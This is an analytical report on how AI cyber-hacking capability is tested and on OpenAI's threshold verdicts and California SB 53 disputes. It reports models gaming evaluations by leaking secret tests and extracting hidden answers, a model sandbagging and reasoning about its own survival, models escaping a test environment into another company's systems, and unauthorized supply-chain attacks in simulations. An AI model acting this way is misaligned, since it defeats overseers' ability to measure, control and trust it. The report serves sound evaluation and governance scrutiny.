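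Petrov and Volkov propose elicitation bounties, which are prizes for whoever gets the best performance out of a model. Bounties are a cheap way to find what a single team missed, though the right people may be hard to attract. Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that build hacking AI and none accepted, but one other startup came forward by itself.

More recently, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that third parties have reportedly used better scaffolding to get more cyber capability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured. It warns that there is no reliable way yet to assess these capabilities, so we don't know how much tests usually underestimate them.

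### Models that cheat

The tester may also be unable to tell what a score means because the model has gamed the test. METR had this problem in June 2026 while estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR used software tasks and drew conclusions about software and research work, not hacking, so the result is not direct evidence for or against OpenAI's cyber verdict.

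METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
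|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Discarding the attempts instead left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research, based on the general trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI.

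Scoring would be even harder in a hacking test. A model that breaks into the marking software has failed the exercise but has also exploited software, which is the skill being tested. Counting this as a failure could hide a real ability, but counting it as a success could exaggerate that ability, because testers don't usually defend their marking software the way a bank defends its network. The safest course is probably to report both scores and describe what the model did. METR also thinks prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so testers have some control over the problem.

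### How much testing is enough

No developer can try every tool, prompt and budget. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, it said the model had not produced a complete browser exploit, but limited that claim to "the conditions tested". It acknowledged that benchmarks cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

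The critics mostly accept that there is a limit to how much testing is worth paying for. In an earlier post, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, Stein-Perlman allowed that full testing may waste money if a model is far from dangerous. AISI's results help explain the cost. If each doubling of the budget brings the same gain, each new gain costs as much as the tester has already spent.

But to rule out a risk, a developer need only test a model with as much effort as a plausible attacker would make. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,500. Long cyber ranges and more expensive models would cost more, but a leading developer or a successful ransomware gang could easily afford them. The European Union's Code of Practice already adopts a similar standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must use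 at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model.

AISI mainly asks testers to publish their limits on tokens, steps, time and money. It also asks them to report a curve of scores at different budgets, so that readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. Wei and colleagues want testers to keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and to show that it has. OpenAI has moved some way towards this by reporting performance in the GPT-5.6 system card at several levels of reasoning effort (the amount of thinking the model does), rather than a single score.

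Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a model succeeds once in twenty attempts at $10 each, a success costs $200. That may be a bargain for an attacker, even though a 5% success rate sounds reassuring.

If a model's score is still rising when the testing budget runs out, the developer can add a safety margin. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes such margins, and an August version by METR (2025) bases them on how uncertain the assessment is. AISI's results suggest one way to calculate a margin. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five percentage points per doubling. If the developer tested at 2 million tokens and expects attackers to use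 eight times as many, it should add the gain from three doublings and treat the model as though it had scored about 21%. The method's weakness is that it assumes the score keeps rising at the same rate, and AISI still considers it an open question whether runs with few tokens can predict runs with many.

Any margin will also shrink after release as tokens get cheaper. A budget that only a government could afford when the developer ran its tests may be affordable for an ordinary criminal a year or two later. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice requires signatories to keep running lighter tests throughout a model's life. Signatories choose what triggers these tests, such as the time elapsed or the amount of computing used to run the model.

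## What did outside testers find?

A test with a generous budget can still measure the wrong thing. A developer that rules out a dangerous capability also has to assume that its tests measure what the threshold describes, and that a model that fails them would fail against real targets too. Much of the public evidence on these two assumptions comes from outside testers, especially AISI and the security firm Irregular. AISI builds imitation company networks for models to attack, while Irregular has them attack real products.

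### Why CTFs stopped being enough

Both testers moved to harder material because models had started to solve nearly all of the older exercises. This is saturation, the point at which scores are so high that a test no longer separates models or rules anything out. Most of the CTF challenges OpenAI first collected are also saturated, so it picked 63 others that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. Three versions later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them. Challenges chosen because one model usually fails them look hard at first, but the next model may not share its weaknesses.

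In AISI's tests, no model could complete an expert-level CTF before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI agreed with OpenAI's objection that CTFs test skills in isolation, while a real attacker has to chain many steps together.

OpenAI uses its CTFs to show that a model has reached High, and a saturated suite can still do that. But OpenAI had to determine whether Sol was also Critical, and a saturated suite can't distinguish a Critical model from one that is only High.

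High scores are also easy to misread. In spring 2026, AISI gave GPT-5.5 an average of 71.4% on its expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's July system card for GPT-5.6 lists AISI's expert-level score for GPT-5.5 as 85.0%, plus or minus 11.6 points. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. AISI may have changed the tasks or the scoring between the two reports, since Mythos Preview's score had also changed, from 73% in AISI's first post to 68.6% in the figures Digital Watch reported. Or AISI may have retested a later version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns that its own comparison scores for older models come from recent versions and may "vary slightly", but a difference of about 14 points is more than a slight variation.

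Sol scored 95.0%, plus or minus 9.8 points, on the expert tasks. Comparing that with the older score of 71.4% misleadingly suggests a gain of almost 24 points from one model to the next. In the July card, the gap between the two models is 10 points and their ranges overlap, so the expert tasks are only weak evidence that Sol is better at hacking.

### The UK institute's ranges

AISI's first cyber range to get much attention, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6,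 averaged 16.

The table gives AISI's published range results in rough order.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | Harder or different ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | "Cooling Tower": not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 | "Doing Life": reached step 21 of 23 in 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 | "Cooling Tower": 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | "Doing Life": reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10, never finished; "Zero Energy": never solved |
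| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | "Zero Energy": all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not reported | "Zero Energy": all 12 runs |

GPT-5.5 also has two scores: OpenAI's July card gives 2 successes, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 3. With only ten attempts, a difference of one success matters. If Sol and GPT-5.5 were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 7 against 2 about 7% of the time, and one as wide as 7 against 3 about 18% of the time. The order of the models is therefore less certain than the overall rise, from no successes before April to more than half of attempts in July.

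The "Cooling Tower" range is about operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview first failed it after getting stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, before reaching the industrial systems. The failure therefore did not measure the model's ability to attack those systems, and AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at it. The later version of Mythos Preview solved the range, so a verdict on the earlier version would already have been out of date. AISI pointed out that new versions of the same model can change its estimates of what the best models can do.

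"Doing Life" adds some security to the design, with antivirus software on every machine and outdated protocols switched off. OpenAI says its overall difficulty is similar to that of "The Last Ones". Sol never finished it but came close, reaching step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts.

Cheating also complicated AISI's cyber tests. Sol tried it in 12% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%. On one task that had no honest solution, Sol used login details it had found to run code on an outside service, and set off a security alert at AISI.

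All of these networks were easier to attack than a well-run company's, because nobody was defending them and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It reached much the same conclusion about Sol in July.

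An easy range, like a CTF suite, can help rule out a cyber risk only while models fail it. Once a model succeeds, the developer has to argue that real defences would have stopped it, which the range can't test because it has no defenders. AISI anticipated this problem in April, when it wrote that environments without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

### Zero Energy

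AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as testing whether a model can discover an attack path by itself and exploit it.

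*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the company's network as three separate sets of Windows accounts and machines, for the corporate, management and research sides, so a stolen corporate login does not automatically open the research systems. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the computers. The model started on a machine with hacking tools and a network connection but no login. Beyond that, AISI gave it only an objective, which was to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the main administrator's password on the research side.

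AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two Astra models solved the range in every run they completed, and that Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models did original research, forming hypotheses about the hardened services, running experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

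AISI had misconfigured the router, which let the models fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network. The models could then reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines on the network's outer edge, a stage the range was meant to include.

There was also no human or AI team to respond to alerts from the security software, which ran automatically. This matters because the median attack takes 15 or 42 hours, so a competent security team that noticed something in the first hour would have plenty of time to act. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The software patches dated from before September, so they were at least two months old by the November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

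In other ways, Zero Energy could be harder to break into than a real company. It is small and tidy, with no real users and none of the forgotten old systems through which real attackers often get in. AISI also thinks that better tools, bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

These problems weaken the claim that GPT-6 Astra could take over a hardened company. They weaken the comparison between models much less, because Sol attacked the same network and failed. Something important changed between Sol and Astra, regardless of how well the range represents a hardened company.

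AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. The results mainly concern the attack condition. OpenAI didn't define "hardened", so AISI more or less supplied its own example, and a sceptic could object that a network without defenders isn't hardened. AISI's agreement came three months after OpenAI first rated Astra Critical.

The Astra models saturated Zero Energy, the range AISI built, on its first use. Constantin quotes Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, as saying that the models "blew through" the evaluations and that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI can still use Zero Energy to rule out capabilities in weaker models, but it will need another range to measure the models that come after Astra.

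### How fast cyber ability is growing

AISI has also tried to measure the trend, using its shorter tasks. It calculates a time horizon, as METR does for software, but for an 80% success rate instead of 50%. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models' time horizons over time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold in a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI did not know whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

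The February figure is fairly robust to leaving out any single model, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solve them too reliably for the suite to show how much longer a task either model could manage. AISI keeps the token budget low partly because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a trend.

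METR's results on software tasks give a similar rate, a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024 by AISI's calculation. This fits AISI's view, reported by The Decoder, that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working autonomously. If that is right, a developer can't keep a model below a cyber threshold just by not training it to hack.

The trend also limits how long any safety margin lasts. If a developer finds that its model can handle tasks half as long as the ones it considers dangerous, the best models would close that gap in less than five months at the February rate.

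### Real products with no planted flaws

Irregular built FrontierCyber to test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in products that people use, which ranges mostly don't test. The model gets a current, off-the-shelf product, either software or a device such as a phone, and an objective that the testers can check, such as reading a file it should not have access to. The testers don't plant flaws or tell the model where to look. Irregular sorts the challenges into four bands by predicted difficulty and adjusts the ratings after seeing how models do.

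Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges. OpenAI published the full counts in its system card.

| Band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 44 | 3 of 44 |
| Medium | 10 of 77 | 5 of 80 |
| Hard | 4 of 67 | 3 of 69 |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 19 of 197 | 11 of 205 |

Irregular describes three of Sol's successes, two of which involved widely used products. In one, Sol found a zero-day in a popular open-source database that let someone with a restricted, read-only account run commands on the server and take over the whole database. Irregular estimates that an experienced professional would need several days to find and exploit it. Another success affected several current phones from a major manufacturer, including fully updated ones. The victim only had to install a malicious app for it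 to be able to read, change or delete other apps' files. Irregular disclosed all the flaws to the parties responsible.

In the third case, Sol had to break out of a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of the computer. It looked through the sandbox's public source code and found a bug fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began and that the installed version did not yet have. Sol worked out what the bug was and finished a working exploit about five hours after the fix appeared. The developers shipped the fix to users four days later.

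The developers already knew about the sandbox flaw, so it was not a zero-day and does not strictly meet the vulnerability condition for Critical. But for almost four days, anyone who could do what Sol did would have had a working attack against every user. A threshold defined by zero-days may therefore miss a capability that does similar damage.

### Reading 19 out of 197

The FrontierCyber result can reassure or alarm, depending on the question. It is reassuring about whether Sol can break into any target it is given. Sol failed about nine times in ten, and none of its 19 successes were in the top band, Elite. Irregular found "clear limitations against hardened targets", along with trouble coordinating long operations and staying hidden. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, Sol succeeded at least once in 7 of 11 scenarios but in only 28% of attempts. OpenAI's vulnerability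 condition for Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels in many" hardened critical systems, and Sol's FrontierCyber successes look well short of that.

But an attacker can often choose the target, and to such an attacker the number and severity of the successes matter much more than the failure rate. A criminal who finds one serious flaw in a common database can use it against every company running that database, and loses only time and money on the 178 unsolved challenges. Irregular notes that every solved challenge was a successful attack on a current, commonly used system.

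Both readings can be right, because a success rate and a count of serious flaws measure different things. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on breadth, so the low success rate supports OpenAI's verdict, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

The lack of solves in the Elite band is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that could solve one in five challenges of that difficulty would still fail all nine about 13% of the time. The bands also don't track difficulty very well. Sol did about as well on Medium challenges as on Easy ones, and in a later comparison it did slightly better on Hard than on either.

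That comparison comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges. Irregular reports that Sol solved 34 of 226 on the same version of the benchmark.

| Band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol's success rate on Hard challenges had risen from 4 of 67 (6%) in July to 17%, and Irregular mentions no change to the model. The selection of challenges had clearly changed, and some may have needed only a known vulnerability. Irregular also reports the best result from several agent set-ups, so a better set-up could account for part of the rise. Sol's averages on Irregular's smaller Atomic Challenges fell by four to six points in all three categories. The July figure of 19 out of 197 was one measurement under one set of conditions, and a rule-out that depended on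 it would need a fairly wide margin.

The Atomic Challenges are themselves close to saturated. Sol solved all 22 at least once in July and Astra, the stronger model, solved 20, so ranking them by the number of challenges solved would wrongly put Sol ahead.

### What GPT-5.5 had already found

According to Irregular, GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws that Sol found. Irregular concludes that Sol's findings reflect an ability the previous generation already had. Sol's average cost per success was similar to or slightly higher than GPT-5.5's.

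This is a good argument that releasing Sol added little danger, because an attacker who could get past the safeguards on GPT-5.5 already had most of what Sol offered. But it doesn't show that Sol is below the threshold, because the threshold is a level of ability and the comparison measures only the change from the previous model. If the flaws are serious enough to count against Sol's below-threshold verdict, they count equally against GPT-5.5's. A developer that keeps accepting new models because each is only slightly better than the last could cross a threshold without ever seeing a large improvement.

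If two models can find the same bug in a popular database, other people using similar models may well find it too. The company that maintains the database could also find it this way, but it would have to look before others do.

### How independent are the testers?

AISI relied on OpenAI for early access to Sol, under what OpenAI calls an "ongoing partnership". But AISI is part of a UK government department, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI's money. So far it has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models.

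Irregular worked with OpenAI on both of its assessments, and in both it thanks the company for its "commitment to testing and security". It doesn't say in either post who paid for the work or whether OpenAI could ask for changes before publication. AISI doesn't say in its April post on Mythos Preview whether Anthropic reviewed the text.

The testers also overlap. Irregular helped AISI build its advanced CTFs, as The Decoder reports, so a good result from one is not fully independent confirmation of the other's. SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, which OpenAI's models beat, and it has a commercial tie to OpenAI. SpecterOps (2026) announced on 5 November that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would bring one of OpenAI's security products to its customers. AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra five days later. There is no sign that the partnership affected the results, and most of the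 design work probably came earlier, but SpecterOps now benefits when OpenAI's models look like capable hackers.

A developer's summary of outside testing can also differ from the tester's own account. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports the findings of AISI and Irregular in its own words. OpenAI describes a new database flaw that let read-only users change and delete data, while Irregular describes a database flaw that let such users run commands on the server. If these are the same flaw, OpenAI gave the milder version. OpenAI's summary also leaves out the sandbox escape.

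The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's counterpart to AISI. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on CAISI's cyber tests of the model, alongside those of AISI and Irregular. The cyber chapter of the GPT-5.6 card has outside results only from AISI and Irregular, so it has no US government finding to compare with the British one on Sol.

None of the AISI and Irregular publications discussed here calls a developer's verdict wrong. AISI commented directly on only one verdict, agreeing that the Astra models are Critical. For Sol, it described the kind of network the model could attack and left OpenAI to decide whether that met the threshold. Irregular came closest to disagreeing, by reporting less capability than OpenAI had. It wrote that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", although OpenAI had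 rated Astra Critical partly for breaking a hardened browser. The browser exploit in Irregular's own testing worked with the content sandbox turned off, and a complete attack would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. OpenAI and Irregular ran different tests, so both may be right, but Irregular didn't discuss the conflict.

Whatever the reason for this restraint, it doesn't mean that testers endorse the verdicts. Fear of losing access could explain it, but AISI has published unwelcome findings about the models themselves. On 28 September, four weeks after OpenAI rated Astra Critical, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. A more ordinary explanation is that testers see only their own results, not everything the developer has, and that to dispute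 a verdict they would have to apply a threshold whose key words nobody has defined.

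## What must a developer do when it cannot rule a threshold out?

Undefined words in a threshold do little harm until tests no longer clearly show that a model falls short of it. The developer then has to decide what the words mean and whether to treat the model as having reached the threshold despite the doubt. OpenAI had to make these decisions in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

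### High without proof

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI released as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI looked at cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each one took three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or stay hidden. It matched each skill to a test and set a pass mark, which it calls a canary threshold.

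| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional CTFs | About the same | About the same |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Whole attacks | Cyber range with 15 scenarios | 8 solved | 12 solved |

OpenAI describes passing all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. If that's right, a model that fails any of them is below High, and a model that passes them all may or may not be High. This argument is clearer than the one OpenAI gave for o3 in 2025, since readers can see what kind of failure would clear a model. But OpenAI still didn't publish the pass marks. The argument also holds only if each test is necessary, and CVE-Bench covers only web applications. A model that was erratic at attacking websites might still be good at attacking operating systems, and OpenAI's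 rule would wrongly clear it.

OpenAI had placed the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap between the scores of 87% and 90% is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. Either the pass mark happened to fall in that gap and the earlier verdict depended on a few attempts, or OpenAI judged consistency partly by something else.

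The change on the range was larger, although a scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 16 tries. But GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, and it did slightly worse than its predecessor on Irregular's vulnerability challenges (72% against 75%).

In 2025 OpenAI might well have used this mixed evidence to place the model below High. When Deep Research did well on CTFs, the company argued that high scores didn't prove danger because real attacks are harder than exercises. In February 2026 it made the same point about all three tests but drew the opposite conclusion. Tests that can't show a model is dangerous also can't show that a model which passes them is safe. A precautionary designation puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to rule out the danger, so a model whose danger is uncertain gets the stronger safeguards by default.

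OpenAI's precautionary safeguards included an automated monitor that looks for harmful or high-risk hacking requests. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24% of the model responses it flagged should have been flagged. Much of the burden of such false alarms falls on people doing legitimate security work, and if GPT-5.3-Codex was really below High, that burden brought little benefit. OpenAI evidently thought that applying unnecessary safeguards was a less serious mistake than leaving out necessary ones, and given the harm that defines High, it was probably right.

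A precautionary label can also be mistaken for a finding that the model reached the threshold, when it means only that the developer could not rule this out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left out that caveat when he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

### The Midas Project's allegation

Most of the safeguards that come with High are meant to stop outsiders from misusing a model. One set guards against misalignment, in which the model itself works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Days after the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped that set.

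The allegation had legal weight because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance. It largely lets developers decide what those frameworks contain. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a breach would be "especially embarrassing" because a company only has to pick a plan, be honest about it and change it openly when necessary.

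OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the misalignment safeguards apply only when a model has High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, OpenAI said, so those safeguards were not required.

OpenAI did not argue that a precautionary High classification counts for less than a proven one. It also could not easily have argued that its existing measures were good enough. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a full safeguards report on internal use. The dispute was therefore about whether the duty applied at all.

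### Which reading does the framework support?

Under its framework, OpenAI will not deploy a High model "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized", but this leaves open which risks count. The best outside evidence on whether the need for misalignment safeguards depends on a model's autonomy is a reading from April 2025, before anyone had a stake in the answer. Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed what each High threshold triggers, and for cyber the list included "(for large-scale internal deployment) misalignment safeguards, probably". It did not mention autonomy as a condition. The "probably" helps OpenAI a little, because even then a careful and unfriendly reader wasn't certain.

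OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous". It conceded that readers could take the safeguards to be required "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities of a model", and promised to state its "intended meaning" more explicitly in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

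The wording favours the critics. OpenAI's condition makes sense as policy, since a model that can hack but can't keep working unsupervised would struggle to copy itself out of the company or sabotage months of research. But a condition that decides whether a duty exists belongs in the rule, and OpenAI announced its interpretation in the document it published to release the model. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A safety framework isn't a contract, but the same reasoning applies because only OpenAI could have clarified the wording in advance.

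Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence has a problem. The company admitted it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies, such as a benchmark of work in a computer terminal. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability on these proxies and that internal experts agreed. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks of autonomous work.

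The system card also contains evidence that supports the critics. In its cyber chapter, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on the range suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's CAISI found the model still producing new results after tens of hours and 50 million tokens, though CAISI's experts were involved in that work. These findings don't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, but they make it hard to rule out. OpenAI treated the model as High for cyber ability only because it could not rule that ability out, yet for autonomy, which it could measure less well, it accepted a lack of proof that the model had it.

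OpenAI also said it had no evidence that the model was inclined to misbehave in the ways the safeguards are meant to prevent. That claim was slightly too strong, because Apollo Research, which tested the model for OpenAI, found low rates of covert action but documented cases where the model underperformed on purpose and reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release.

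### The renewed charge and the state's response

The Midas Project made the argument again in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. The models reportedly worked independently for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Johnston told Nolan (2026) that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now".

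The intrusion removes OpenAI's excuse for models released after GPT-5.3-Codex. It does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, because the intrusion involved newer models. OpenAI's one possible remaining defence was that the disputed duty covers large-scale internal deployment, whereas the July models were being tested. That would be a poor distinction, since a model under test can do as much damage as one that staff are using.

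OpenAI also appears to have been building the missing safeguards. In July it described a new monitoring system for a long-running model used inside the company. The system could interrupt a session so that the user could examine it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, the system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. In August, after saying it could not rule out Critical for Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to all of that model's agentic work, including training and evaluation. By then it was treating misalignment safeguards as necessary in practice, whether or not the 2025 text required them.

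California has so far responded without addressing this question. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August it announced an investigation into the July intrusion. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) records a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. The state sued in mid-November.

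The cover of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet weighed these allegations. A judge can decide whether the public was misled or endangered without deciding what High triggers, so the suit leaves the February dispute unsettled.

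The Midas Project had meanwhile made a simpler complaint, about the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that OpenAI published in May to comply with the law. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had committed in this document to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including cyber offence and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $1 million. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and described the new framework as an explanation of how its existing practices fit the regulations.

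This allegation is stronger than the one in February because anyone can see that a card has no tier in it without interpreting "in conjunction with". OpenAI might still answer that it assigned the tiers privately, if the framework allows that, but the argument would then be about whether it did.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, like its critics, now wanted a tougher version of a law it had opposed.

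### Anthropic's missing line

Nobody could make an accusation like the February one against Anthropic over its cyber verdicts, because the company had no cyber commitment in effect to break. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a specified capability without the required safeguards. It investigated cyber capability but did not specify a level that would trigger this promise. Critics could still fault it for testing a model badly or describing the results misleadingly.

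Anthropic's policy became looser in 2026. Gallagher writes that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and made it the company's legally binding document. The framework attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers, so Anthropic doesn't have to do anything when a model moves up a tier. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the central commitment to pause when the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. In Gallagher's account, the framework is vague and Anthropic's detailed promises aren't legally binding. Gallagher writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it was designed to be easy to pass.

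Gallagher was writing for the group that accused OpenAI and is not a neutral judge. But Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

Anthropic's reasons concern its policy as a whole, not cyber in particular. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while rivals were "blazing ahead".

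Karnofsky describes a real defect in below-threshold verdicts. The more a company stands to lose if a model crosses a threshold, the less anyone should trust that company to decide whether it has. OpenAI fit this pattern in February, when it interpreted its own framework in a way that let the release go ahead. Dropping the threshold removes the temptation to misreport which side a model is on, but also removes outsiders' means of checking. Having someone outside the company interpret the results would address the same temptation and keep the check.

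### Is vagueness ever useful?

Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher cites as a defender of SB 53's approach, argues that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good standards into law. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. It published its definition of High in April 2025, and by July it had rebuilt its CTF set, removing tasks that were trivial or measured nothing useful. A pass mark written into the framework in April would have referred to a test that had changed by July.

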